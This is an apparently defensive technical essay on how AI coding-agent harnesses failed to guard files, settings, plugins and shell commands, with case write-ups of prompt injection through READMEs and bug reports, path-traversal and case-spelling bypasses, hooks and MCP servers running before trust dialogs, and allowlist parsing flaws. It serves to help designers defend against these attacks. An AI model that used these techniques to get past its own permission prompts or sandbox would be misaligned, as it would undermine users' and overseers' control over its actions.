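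Moving one setting would not have been enough, however. When Microsoft asked for more information, the researcher pointed out that the agent could also write to `.vscode/tasks.json` or add a malicious MCP server. Embrace The Red notes a related danger for developers who use several agents in one project. Each agent usually keeps its settings in the project folder, so if an agent's harness protects only its own files, that agent could extend another's list of permitted commands.

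### The repairs and their gaps

VS Code's next defence was a list of sensitive files. From version 1.104, the August 2025 release, agent mode asked for confirmation before changing them (GitHub, 2025). The harness therefore had to recognise these files in every request, whichever tool the agent used and however it wrote the path.

In November 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-62453, a flaw that let an attacker bypass VS Code's protection of sensitive files. The attacker needed access to the project's repository, where they could place a malicious file and wait for the user to ask Copilot to review it. GitHub's *GHSA-mc3j-5pr5-wj7r* (2025) records another bypass from the same month, CVE-2025-62449, in the Copilot Chat extension. It is a path traversal flaw, in which a file path leads outside the folder a program is supposed to stay within, typically by using `..`, the symbol for the folder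 above. OSV's *CVE-2026-45482* (2026) describes another path traversal flaw in Copilot and VS Code, which Microsoft fixed in version 1.123.2 in June 2026. These records are too short to show which line of code was wrong.

In *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, a post from the security company Hacktron, ahacker1 explains one such gap much more fully. The flaw was in the tool some models use to edit files. The model writes a patch, which is text that lists the files to change and the new lines for each. A patch can update a file, add a file, or update a file and move it to a new path.

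The harness read each patch twice, using different code each time. The first pass collected file paths so that the harness could ask the user about any sensitive ones. It recognised the headings for updated and added files but not the heading that gives the destination of a move. The second pass interpreted the whole patch, including moves, and applied it. A patch could therefore name `README.md` as the file to update and `.git/config` as its destination. The harness would check only `README.md`, then write the new contents to git's configuration without asking the user. The destination could even be outside the workspace, such as a shell start-up file.

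The attack could start from a bug report. If a project's maintainer clicked a button to work on the report with the agent, GitHub opened a codespace (a development machine that it hosts) and Copilot automatically processed the report's text. An attacker could then steal the access token stored in the codespace. The attack did not work with Claude models, because they had no access to the patch tool. The bug-report version therefore worked only against users without a paid Copilot licence, for whom GitHub normally chose a model that had access to the tool.

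The post, which Hacktron's *ai-security* page dates to 13 May 2026, gives neither a CVE number nor a fix date. The closest match is CVE-2026-21523. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) classes that flaw as a gap between check and use, as ahacker1 does, and lists a fix in VS Code 1.109.2 on 10 February 2026. The match is uncertain because Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) connects the same number with a setting that sends automatic replies in the terminal. That record's references suggest that the number may cover several flaws. Neither record mentions the patch tool.

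Before version 0.11, the file-writing tool in Amazon's editor Kiro didn't adequately restrict access to files that can cause commands to run. According to GCVE's *Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths* (2026), an attacker could plant instructions that led the agent to write to files such as `.vscode/tasks.json`, and the editor would run the command when the folder was opened. Amazon published the flaw as CVE-2026-10591 in June 2026 and credited the security company Cymulate with finding it. Its severity score is 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.6 under CVSS 4.0. Embrace The Red had identified the same file as a danger in Copilot about ten months earlier. Designers who build on an existing editor inherit its features for running commands, so they can check their own product against published flaws in related ones.

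### Two faulty comparisons

Even a complete list of protected files fails if the harness compares paths incorrectly. Different paths can lead to the same file, and paths that look similar can lead to unrelated folders.

Claude Code made the second kind of mistake in an early version. To decide whether a file lay inside the folder where it started, and so needed no approval, it tested whether the file's path began with the path of that folder. Cymulate, whose researcher Elad Beber found the flaw, showed that a neighbouring folder with a longer name passed this test. The comparison looks like this in Python, with a folder called `shop` as the workspace:

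```python
workspace = "/Users/ana/shop"
target = "/Users/ana/shop-private/notes.txt"

target.startswith(workspace)              # True: the text matches
Path(target).is_relative_to(workspace)    # False: another folder
```

The second test splits each path at the slashes and compares whole names, so `shop-private` no longer counts as `shop`. Beber demonstrated the flaw, CVE-2025-54794, by reading files without permission, but the same faulty test would be just as dangerous if it controlled access for a tool that writes files. On its own, the flaw exposed only folders whose names began with the permitted folder's name. Combined with a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects reads and writes to another path, it could expose any file the user could read. Cymulate gives it a severity score of 7.7, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.111. Beber looked for it because he had already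 found the same mistake in Anthropic's MCP server for files.

Cursor made the opposite mistake, treating one file as two. Windows and macOS file systems normally ignore capitalization, so `.cursor/mcp.json` and `.Cursor/MCP.json` lead to the same file, but Cursor's protection compared the letters exactly. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* explains that an attacker could use prompt injection to change a protected file on such a system and so run code. The flaw, CVE-2025-59944, affects versions up to 1.6.23, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.7. Until then, the MCP settings attacked in CurXecute were still open to attack through a different spelling, even after Cursor had fixed CurXecute itself.

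Git's developers had fixed the same problem in December 2014, a flaw that let a malicious project overwrite git's own settings by including a folder called `.Git`. The fix also covered some less obvious variants of the name. For example, Windows may give a file a second, shortened name, and macOS ignores certain invisible characters in file names on some file systems. A harness that only converts names to lowercase misses these variants.

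### A safe write, step by step

An example can show how a harness avoids these mistakes. Suppose a developer on a Mac has opened the project `/Users/ana/shop`, which already contains a `.vscode` folder. The model sends a patch that updates `README.md` and moves it to `docs/../.VSCode/settings.json`. The new text is harmless and only sets the editor's colour scheme.

The harness first gathers every path that the operation touches, which here means the old path and the new one. For other operations, it may also need to include folders that it will create or every file inside an archive that it will unpack. The harness should interpret the patch only once, turn it into a list of operations, and use that list for both the checks and the write. Copilot's patch tool interpreted patches with two pieces of code, which had different rules for what a patch could contain. If the patch contains an instruction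 that the harness doesn't recognise, the harness should refuse the whole patch.

Next, the harness converts each path to its canonical path, the real location after resolving links, relative parts and letter case. The part `docs/..` enters a folder and leaves it again, so it can be removed if `docs` is an ordinary folder. If `docs` is a symbolic link, `..` may lead somewhere else, so the harness should have the operating system resolve the path rather than just edit the text. The function in Claude Code's faulty check removed relative parts but didn't follow links. Some functions follow links but leave the letter case as it was typed, including the standard `fs.realpath` in Node.js, which many harnesses run on.

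A new file has no canonical path yet, so the harness can resolve the nearest existing folder and add the remaining names, after refusing any `..` among them. In the example, this gives `/Users/ana/shop/.vscode/settings.json`.

The harness can now compare this path with the workspace's path, one directory name at a time. The path is inside the workspace, so the write passes this test. A write outside the workspace would need approval regardless of the file's contents.

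A file inside the workspace can still be harmful, so the harness also classifies it. The destination is an editor settings file, which belongs on the protected list. This step should ignore letter case on every operating system. At worst, a Linux user will have to answer an unnecessary question about a file called `.VSCode`. The workspace test should treat paths that differ only in case as different folders unless the file system reports that they are the same. Both rules make the harness ask the user when it is unsure.

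A file's classification must be the same whether the agent creates, edits, moves, or deletes it. CurXecute was possible because creating and editing a file had separate rules, and Copilot's patch tool mishandled moves. Deletions need the same care because deleting a settings file may remove prohibitions it contains.

Because the file is sensitive, the harness asks the user and waits for the answer before it writes anything. It should show the canonical path and the exact change. Showing the original path would mislead the user, especially where symbolic links are involved, as in the GhostApproval attacks. If the user agrees, the harness must change the same file that it checked, which is harder than it sounds.

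### Between the check and the write

In a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. With files, this usually happens because the operating system looks up a path again each time a program uses it, and somebody may have rearranged the folders since the check.

Suppose the agent tries to write to `build/notes.txt`. The harness resolves the path, finds an ordinary folder inside the workspace and approves the write. Before the write happens, another program replaces `build` with a symbolic link to the user's home folder. The harness then writes `notes.txt` to the home folder, even though its checks were correct when it ran them.

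In many programs this gap lasts a fraction of a millisecond, but in a coding agent it can last minutes because the harness may wait for the user to answer an approval prompt. More programs are also running that could change the folders, such as a test the agent started earlier, a background build tool, or a second agent working in the same project. Even if none of them is malicious, their changes can cause the write to end up in the wrong place.

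The gap matters when the attacker's program runs inside a sandbox and the harness runs outside it. The program is allowed to change only the workspace, but by swapping a folder at the right moment, it can get the harness to write to places the program can't. The harness is then a confused deputy, though in this case the language model may not have made any mistake. An attacker whose program already runs with all the user's rights doesn't need this trick, because the program can write to the home folder itself.

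Checking the path again just before the write shortens the gap but doesn't close it. A better method is for the harness to open the destination folder once and use its handle instead of the path. A handle is a reference that the operating system ties to the folder itself, not to its name. The harness checks the folder behind the handle, then creates the file relative to that handle. If another program later replaces the folder with a link, the handle still leads to the original. Linux's `openat2` system call supports this method and can also refuse any path that leaves a given folder or passes through a symbolic link.

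The file's own name can also come to refer to a different file. The harness can guard against this by writing the new text to a temporary file in the same folder and then renaming it to the final name. On macOS and Linux, renaming replaces a symbolic link instead of following it. Renaming also helps with hard links, which give one file two equal names, perhaps one inside the workspace and one outside. The harness can't detect a hard link from a canonical path, but renaming changes only the name in the workspace and leaves the original file unchanged under its other name. If the user approved a particular change to an existing file, the harness should also confirm that the file still has the contents the user saw.

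The check in Copilot's patch tool missed the destination from the start. Nothing changed between the two passes, although ahacker1 describes the flaw as time-of-check to time-of-use. A handle would not have helped, because the harness would have opened and checked the wrong file. Only a single interpretation of the patch would have fixed the flaw. Designers need both repairs because each prevents a failure that the other does not.

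### Protecting a list or asking about every write

All these steps depend on the harness correctly identifying sensitive files. Embrace The Red argues for a simpler rule, that ideally a person should approve every file change before the agent can make it. Many editors already show the differences between the old and new text for this purpose.

There is a strong argument for the simpler rule of requiring approval for every write. A list protects only the files its writers thought to include, and the cases above show how many they can miss. New editor versions add settings, and a developer may have installed tools that the harness's vendor has never heard of. Some sensitive files have ordinary names, like the `config` file of a bare repository. When every write needs approval, these gaps don't matter, and failing to recognise a path no longer lets a change through unseen.

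This rule makes more work for the user. An agent that renames a function may have to edit forty files, and the developer then has to approve forty changes or one very long one. The agent also can't work alone while the developer does something else, which is a large part of its appeal. Users may also approve changes without checking them carefully. In ahacker1's attack, the harmful change to git's configuration went unchecked. A second change made VS Code fetch updates automatically, which triggered the hidden command. ahacker1 expected the user to approve this second change because it looked harmless. Someone who had already approved thirty edits that day would probably have looked at it even less closely.

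Better models may eventually need less supervision. The Stack quoted Michael Stepankin, the GitHub researcher who tested VS Code, as saying that users might one day have to confirm fewer actions, but for now they need to monitor what the model does.

A designer can get much of the benefit of the strict rule, with fewer of its drawbacks, by listing the files an agent may write freely instead of the files that need protection. The harness would let the agent write to the kinds of files that the task needs, such as source code and documentation in certain folders, and ask about everything else, including unknown settings files. Cursor's rule for dotfiles was a rough version of this, since it covered a whole class of files without naming each one. It would have stopped the attack in NVD's account if it had applied to new files, but it would not cover `package.json` or `AGENTS.md`, whose names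 don't begin with a dot.

The harness can also have the agent work on a separate copy of the project and ask the user to approve the changes once, when the work is finished. The editor never opens the copy, so it doesn't act on any settings in it. The user can review all the edits together, and the harness can list changes to sensitive files first. The copy takes up more disk space, and applying the edits requires some care if the developer has changed the original in the meantime. The copy also provides no protection if the agent runs tests or git commands in it without a sandbox.

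The best default for most agents seems to be the reversed list, with no ability to change the harness's own permission settings. Asking the developer to approve every write is reasonable for a short session in a project with valuable credentials, where they would read the changes anyway.

The program that acts on a file can add another check. Cursor needed to be able to write to its MCP settings easily, but it didn't need to start a new server as soon as an entry appeared. If it had asked the developer before running an unfamiliar command, the attack would have failed even though the write had succeeded. Asking first also works when the change came from a shell command, which rules on the file tools can't catch, and when the settings were already in the project the developer downloaded.

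## Loading settings and plugins from a repository

Settings that come with a project are harder to treat with suspicion than settings an agent has just written, because teams put them there on purpose. Claude Code reads `.claude/settings.json` in the project folder, so when a new colleague downloads the team's repository, their agent works the same way as everyone else's without extra setup. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes some uses of shared settings. A hook can run a code formatter after each edit or block changes to production files, and a shared list of MCP servers can connect every developer's agent to the same database and GitHub tools.

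Anyone who can commit to the repository can edit these files. Adding a hook lets them run a command on their colleagues' machines, with their colleagues' rights, without having to mislead the model. Outsiders can slip a settings change into a pull request (a proposed change that a maintainer reviews), or publish a useful-looking project and wait for people to download it. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that reviewers rarely scrutinize settings files as closely as source code, because developers see settings as descriptions of a project rather than as programs.

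Attackers already use project settings to run code. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust a project, and VS Code then ran a task from it. In another case, three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript libraries, installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever a developer reopened the affected project.

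### Check Point's three findings in Claude Code

Between July and October 2025, Check Point Research reported three flaws in how Claude Code loaded project settings. The July report concerned hooks. The researchers wrote a settings file with a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they started Claude Code in the project folder, a dialog asked whether they trusted the files and mentioned execution "with your permission". The calculator opened as soon as they agreed, without the second prompt they had expected because Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command.

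Anthropic rewrote the dialog. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the advisory for this flaw, explains that the old wording didn't make clear that "Yes, proceed" allowed Claude Code to execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Version 1.0.87 has a clearer warning, but one answer still covers every hook in the project.

The clearer warning made users less likely to accept a malicious project, so the researchers looked for a way to run commands without the user's approval. They found one in the settings for MCP servers. A project lists its servers in `.mcp.json`. Two settings approved these servers automatically, one for all of them and the other for those with certain names, and a project could include either setting in its own `.claude/settings.json`. The repository's author could therefore approve the servers on the user's behalf. When the researchers tried this, the calculator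 opened on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it.

They reported this flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval before starting a project's MCP servers, even if the project's settings approve them. GCVE's *GHSA-4FGQ-FPQ9-MR3G* (2025) gives 1.0.111 as the first fixed version. The flaw is CVE-2025-59536, but some reports use that number for the hooks flaw, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6.

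The October report concerned environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. A project's settings can define them without running a command. One of them, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. The researchers set it to the address of a program on their own machine to watch the traffic. Claude Code sent several requests before they had answered the trust dialog, and each request contained their API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer. A malicious project could therefore have sent the key to an attacker's server as soon as the user started Claude Code.

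Anthropic's customers can store files in a shared workspace on its servers. Every workspace key gives access to these files, so one stolen key could expose a whole team's files. The service blocked downloads of files that users had uploaded. The researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which the service treated as its own output and let them download.

Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, on 28 December 2025. Claude Code now makes no requests to the model's address until the user accepts the trust dialog. A harness that delayed only commands would still have leaked the key, so designers also need to delay any network traffic that project settings can redirect.

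### Programs that start before the trust dialog

A harness can also run a repository's commands by accident, when it uses an ordinary tool that reads the repository's settings. Nizry describes how this happened with git in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, a SonarSource post. Claude Code ran `git status` at start-up to learn about the project, before it showed the trust dialog. To find changed files, `git status` runs any program named in `core.fsmonitor`, the git setting involved in the Copilot CLI flaw. Whoever prepared the project folder could therefore run code on the user's machine before the user had answered the dialog.

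In version 2.0.34, Claude Code stopped running `git status` before the dialog. Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other git commands at that point. He tried several settings that can specify a program for git to run. The setting for a pager, which displays long output one screen at a time, had no effect because Claude Code captured the output instead of showing it in a terminal. Settings for external comparison programs also failed because Claude Code requested only file names. But git can also verify the signatures on commits (recorded versions) when it lists a project's history, using a program that the project's configuration can specify. Nizry used that setting to open the calculator before the dialog.

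The first repair had removed one command but didn't change the order of events. Version 2.0.71, from December 2025, fixed the remaining problem by delaying such operations until after the user's decision. It also fixed two of Claude Code's own settings, which Nizry had found could run commands too early. One named a script that supplies the API key, and the other was a type of hook.

Nizry notes that VS Code and the JetBrains editors had the same `git status` flaw earlier, which their developers fixed in versions 1.63.1 and 2021.3.1. Commands other than git can cause the same problem. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code also ran Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, to get its version number before showing the trust dialog. Yarn reads the project's configuration even to report its version, and the configuration can make it load code from the project. Designers therefore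 can't assume that a command is safe because it only reads something.

Cloning a malicious repository copies `.claude/settings.json`, an ordinary project file. Nizry's statement that cloning would have been enough is true of that file but not of `.git/config`, because git creates a new one on the user's machine for each clone. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that, according to Manifold Security, a company that studied the same problem in several agents, cloning, fetching or pulling from a hostile address does nothing. To use `.git/config`, the attacker has to deliver the project folder with that file already inside, for example as an archive.

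Manifold published its GitSpawn study on 1 September 2026. According to grith, a company that sells a security product for coding agents, the study contains eight findings in seven agents. Hyrax, another vendor, says that five of the eight duplicated earlier reports by other researchers, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make and to find. Expert Insights and Hyrax both list Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes Agent as unpatched. They disagree about OpenAI's Codex, which Expert Insights lists as still vulnerable when Manifold published and Hyrax lists as patched.

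A harness can protect its git calls by turning off dangerous settings on each call. grith tested this against one hostile line in a project's git configuration. Setting `core.fsmonitor` to an empty value on the command line blocked the attack, and grith says that Claude Code now does this on every git call. A widely cited setting from 2022 did not help, because it restricts bare repositories and not a project's ordinary configuration. But other git settings can also start programs, such as Nizry's signature setting. Overriding individual settings is therefore a useful precaution once the user trusts a project, but it does not justify running git before then.

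New features can reintroduce the mistake. Cursor's command-line agent can work in a separate copy of the project, which it prepares by running a set-up command from the repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the agent ran this command before asking whether the user trusted the repository. Cursor had fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-64109, in 2025, five months before it added this feature. Manifold reported the problem on 20 July 2026, and three days later Cursor changed the agent to ask first. Manifold says that a related gap in the sandbox remains.

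Cursor closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability. It argued, among other things, that the attack works only if the user opens an attacker's repository. Manifold replied that opening repositories is what the product is for. Manifold's argument is stronger, because a trust prompt exists to protect users from repositories that may be hostile, and Cursor's own fix restored the order of steps that the prompt depends on.

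The harness also has to check for itself whether the user has trusted a folder. A Git repository can have several working folders, with a small file linking each extra folder to the main one. Claude Code used this file to recognise trusted projects but didn't check its contents. According to OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), a malicious repository could use the file to link itself falsely to a folder the user had trusted. Claude Code then skipped the trust dialog and ran the repository's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the trusted folder's path, according to Intruder, which lists 2.1.84 as the fixed version.

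### What the user agrees to by trusting a folder

Even if nothing runs too early, users may not learn enough from a single trust question. A flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), led to a disagreement about what users had agreed to. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* reports that the assistant's VS Code extension read a list of MCP servers from the project folder and started them when the developer activated the extension. Wiz's researcher listed a "server" whose command looked up the signed-in AWS account and sent the result to a test address. This worked because the new process had inherited the developer's cloud credentials.

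Wiz says that there was "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check", but AWS's bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), says that the issue "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". The two companies may mean different prompts. The extension could have had no check of its own but stayed inactive until the user answered VS Code's workspace trust question. Neither document confirms this, and Wiz's description of the attack doesn't include a step in which the user trusts the folder.

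In either case, the developer was not shown the server's command. AWS added a prompt for this, evidently because it decided that trusting a folder should not be enough to start a server. It released the fix on 12 May 2026 in version 1.65.0 of the language server, which the extension relies on. Version 1.69.0 also fixes CVE-2026-12958, a flaw involving symbolic links that lead out of the workspace, so that is the version to have. The language server normally updates itself.

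Datadog Security Labs examined what a project could run in Codex and Claude Code after the user trusted it but before the user typed a request. Codex requires a separate review of hooks, but it started a project's MCP servers without one. In Claude Code, a project could change the list of folders the operating system searches for programs, so when Claude Code called git, it ran a program named git from the project. Neither method needed a response from the model or approval of a shell command.

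Datadog concludes that developers should treat trusting a project like running its set-up script, and should open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. This is good advice for users, but designers need to do more. Much of ordinary development involves running a project's code, so asking one broad question about trust at the start makes some sense. However, a developer may open a project just to check whether its code is safe to run. They can make a better decision if the harness shows them the commands it is about to run, and for most projects that list is short.

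### Approval that outlasts what the user approved

Cursor asked developers to approve each MCP server in a project, but it tied the approval only to the server's name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker adds a server to a shared repository with a harmless command, such as one that prints a word. A colleague opens the project, sees the command in the approval prompt and accepts it. The attacker then changes the command but keeps the server's name. The next time the colleague updates or reopens the project, Cursor runs the new command without asking.

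Charikov and colleagues named the flaw MCPoison. To exploit it, an attacker must be able to change the file, either through the shared repository or on the victim's own machine, according to Cursor's advisory as cited in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). This may explain why its severity score, 7.2 in Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, is lower than CurXecute's. But many people can commit to a typical company repository, and so can an attacker who takes over one of their accounts.

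Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July 2025. Its release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt.

Workspace trust has the same weakness if the harness remembers only the folder's path. A developer may trust a project in March, when it contains no hooks, and download an update in April that adds one. From version 0.129.0, according to Datadog Security Labs, Codex addresses this by calculating a hash, or short fingerprint, of each hook's definition. The hash changes if the definition changes, and Codex skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. The hash doesn't cover the files that the definition refers to, so if an approved hook runs a script in the project, a colleague can rewrite the script without changing the hook's hash.

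### Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that nobody checked

Plugins bring the same problem from outside the project. A plugin for a coding agent can bundle instructions, commands, scripts and MCP servers, and users often install plugins from a marketplace. Red Hat (2026) describes a chain in which an instruction calls a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts an MCP server. The user approves the installation but not the individual steps. Without control over versions, a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment.

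Pinning is meant to prevent this. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its files and history, so changing a plugin produces a new identifier. A marketplace can pin a plugin by recording the identifier of the commit its reviewers checked, and the agent should then install only that version. The pin is therefore an approval of specific content, provided somebody compares the content with the pin.

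In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that four agents did not make this comparison. A git branch is a name that the repository's owner can move from one commit to another, and some hosting services accept a branch name that looks like a commit identifier. When Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot requested the pinned commit, git could select such a branch instead. Gemini CLI handled the request differently but also omitted the comparison, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*.

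An attacker has to control the plugin's repository, either by publishing a plugin that people come to rely on or by taking over somebody else's. AIR says it has shown that both are practical. It reports that a plugin it published spread to more than 26,000 agents, and that it found 925 skills (packages of instructions for agents) that their original maintainers no longer controlled. Once the attacker controls the repository, the victim doesn't have to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves a pin to a newer version, the agent may fetch the attacker's code for a plugin that the user installed months ago.

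The fix is to run a comparison after git finishes and before the harness loads any part of the plugin. In the sketch below, `git` is a function that runs git in the plugin's folder and returns its output.

```python
git("checkout", pinned_commit)

if git("rev-parse", "HEAD") != pinned_commit:
    raise RuntimeError("Git selected a different version")

load_plugin()
```

`HEAD` is git's name for the commit currently in the folder. If the comparison fails, the harness should delete the new copy and keep the old one.

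Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 18 September 2026, according to Help Net Security, and on 6 October Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) still described the flaw as fixed in only some agents. Google has deprecated Gemini CLI and doesn't plan to fix it, so existing installations will remain vulnerable. Google advises users to move to Antigravity, which doesn't use this kind of pinning. Moving avoids the faulty check but doesn't give users another way to keep a plugin at a reviewed version.

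GitHub responded that its own service rejects branches and tags that imitate commit identifiers. AIR replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Both statements are correct, so as a precaution, Copilot users can use only plugins from GitHub repositories until Microsoft releases a fix.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* calls this "a flaw no marketplace can fix", because the faulty step happens on the user's machine. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace product were not affected. A marketplace can reduce the danger, for instance by keeping its own copies of plugins so that the original authors can't change them. But it can't protect a user whose agent also installs plugins from elsewhere, so the agent has to make the comparison itself.

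### A safer start-up procedure

Suppose a developer called Ana downloads her new team's project, `shop`, and starts a coding agent in it. The project's settings contain a rule against reading a file of passwords, a rule that allows all shell commands, and an MCP server called `formatter`. None of this is malicious, but the harness can't verify that yet.

The harness first looks up the folder's canonical path in its own record of trusted folders, which it keeps outside the project. It finds no entry, so it has to ask Ana. Until she answers, it doesn't start any other program in the folder (not even git), load plugins from the project, or send anything to an address the project supplies. It may read the settings as text to show them to her, because parsing a command doesn't run it.

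The harness can then treat each kind of setting according to what it could do:

| Setting in the repository | Before Ana trusts the folder | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that forbid actions | Apply them | Apply them |
| Rules that permit actions or approve servers | Ignore them | Ignore them, or show them to Ana as suggestions |
| Hooks, MCP servers and helper scripts | Read them as text only | Run each one after Ana approves its exact command |
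| Environment variables | Ignore them | Accept only names on a short allowlist |
| Addresses that receive requests or keys | Ignore them | Show the address and ask |
| Plugins | Don't fetch or load them | Install the reviewed version and compare it with the pin |

The row on permissions is the strictest because a repository's author should never be able to answer a question meant for its user. Anthropic has had to fix more than one flaw that made this possible. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes one in which Claude Code could start in a permissive mode without showing the trust prompt, which made it easier for a malicious repository to run tools. If Ana wants to allow all shell commands, she can allow them in her own settings.

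Environment variables need an allowlist because designers can't list all the dangerous ones. Datadog Security Labs points out that any program can treat any variable as something to execute. A project that needs a variable for its tests can set it in the test command, where the usual rules for commands apply.

Ana trusts the folder, and the harness now shows her that `formatter` would run `node tools/format-server.js`. A description such as "this project uses one MCP server" would not be enough, since the name and description also come from the repository. The harness should show the complete command, with its arguments and the folder in which it will run. If Ana approves, the harness saves a record like this one outside the project:

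```json
{
  "project": "/Users/ana/shop",
  "server": "formatter",
  "command": ["node", "tools/format-server.js"],
  "definition_hash": "sha256:41c0...",
  "script_hash": "sha256:9be7..."
}
```

The first hash covers everything in the server's definition, including its arguments, working folder and environment variables. The second covers the script that the command runs. Each time before it starts the server, the harness recalculates both hashes and compares them with the record. If a colleague adds an argument or edits the script, one of the hashes no longer matches, so the harness leaves the server off and shows Ana the old and new versions side by side. It should do the same if the files change during a session, for example when she downloads her colleagues' latest work.

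Designers have to choose how much each hash covers. Cursor's check is triggered even by an added space, which is safe but causes some unnecessary prompts. A harness can avoid these by hashing the definition after parsing it, as long as it starts the server from that same parsed definition. Otherwise, two parsers could interpret the file differently, as happened in Copilot's patch tool.

The script is harder to cover completely. If `format-server.js` loads another file from the project, a change to that file can alter what the server does without changing either hash. The harness could hash the whole `tools` folder, or the whole project, but then Ana would have to approve the server again after almost every update. Some commands also download the latest version of a package each time they run, so the code can change while every file in the project stays the same. For these, the harness can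 require an exact version and check the downloaded package, as with plugins. These checks can still miss some changes, which is a reason to run the server in a sandbox.

Teams that adopted shared settings to spare new colleagues the setup work may dislike all these approval questions. An organisation can avoid most of them by distributing approved hooks and servers through settings that its administrators control, separately from any repository. Codex already lets hooks from managed configuration run without the individual user's review. Developers still get the same tools without effort, but only administrators, rather than everyone who can commit to the project, can add a command that runs without asking the user.

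## Deciding which shell commands run without approval

The model writes most of a coding agent's shell commands during the task, so nobody can approve them in advance. To find out why a test fails, an agent may list a folder, search for a function's name, look through the project's history and run the test several times. If the developer had to approve every command, they would spend much of the session approving commands like `ls` and `grep`.

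Most harnesses therefore let some commands run without asking. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) describe the usual order. The harness checks the denylist first, then the allowlist, and refers everything else to the user or a reviewing model. Users can often add to the allowlist by telling the harness not to ask about a command again. The harness makes all these decisions from the command's text, before the shell interprets it.

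### How a shell interprets a line

A shell can change a line considerably before it starts any program. Suppose Ana's project folder contains two files, `README.md` and `TODO.md`, and the shell receives this line:

```
e"ch"o "Notes for $USER:" *.md && date
```

| Step | What the shell does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Finds `&&`, which separates two commands | `e"ch"o "Notes for $USER:" *.md` and `date` |
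| Expand | Replaces `$USER` with the user's name and `*.md` with the matching file names | `e"ch"o "Notes for ana:" README.md TODO.md` |
| Remove quotes | Drops the quotation marks but keeps the text between them together | `echo` with three arguments |
| Look up and run | Carries out `echo` itself, then searches a list of folders for a program called `date` | A line of text, then the date |

The expansion step can also run programs, through command substitution. In `echo "$(date)"`, the shell runs `date` and puts its output into the line before starting `echo`. After all these steps, each program interprets its arguments by its own rules.

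A harness that checks a command's original text has to predict the result of every step. Most of the flaws below occur because a harness fails to do this.

### Gemini CLI checked only the first command

Google released Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, on 25 June 2025. Two days later the security company Tracebit reported that a malicious project could make it run any command without the user noticing. Gemini CLI asked before it ran a shell command, but the user could choose not to be asked about that command again during the session. To recognise an approved command, the harness extracted the first program name from the line and ignored the rest. In simplified form, the check worked like this:

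```python
approved = {"grep"}
line = "grep Setup README.md; echo hello"

line.split()[0] in approved    # True, so the whole line runs
```

The user approved `grep`, which searches text, but the shell also runs the command after the semicolon, `echo hello`. An attacker could replace `echo hello` with any other command.

In Tracebit's attack, the researchers hid instructions in a README that otherwise contained the GNU General Public License, a long legal text that experienced developers recognise and skip. When the user asked about the project, the instructions first led the model to search the README for set-up steps with `grep`. A user might well approve `grep` for the whole session, since the request was sensible and one search is often not enough. The model then requested a second command that also began with `grep` but went on to send the user's environment variables, which often include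 secret keys, to a server.

Gemini CLI displayed every command it ran, even approved ones, so an attentive user could still have spotted the theft afterwards. But Tracebit found that if the line produced some output and contained a very long run of spaces, the part after the spaces ran without appearing on the screen.

Google fixed the flaw in version 0.1.14 on 25 July. The new version shows the whole line and asks about each additional program. Several other people had found the faulty check independently in the month since the release. Google told Tracebit that its security model centred on sandboxing and that anyone working without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. But Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, so the approval check was the main barrier for users who kept that setting.

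The basic fix is to split the line as the shell would and require approval for every part. According to Anthropic, Claude Code recognises semicolons, pipes, line breaks and several other separators, and runs a line without asking only if each command in it qualifies. If the user permanently approves a combined line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval. Approving `git status && npm test` therefore creates a rule for `npm test`, which covers that command in later lines regardless of what comes before it.

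### Claude Code's read-only commands

Tracebit also tried its attack on Claude Code and Codex and found neither vulnerable, because both parsed commands more carefully. But Claude Code's checks had other flaws. Early versions compared each command with a list of regular expressions, which are patterns that describe permitted text. Commands that matched, such as `echo` and `pwd`, ran without the user's approval.

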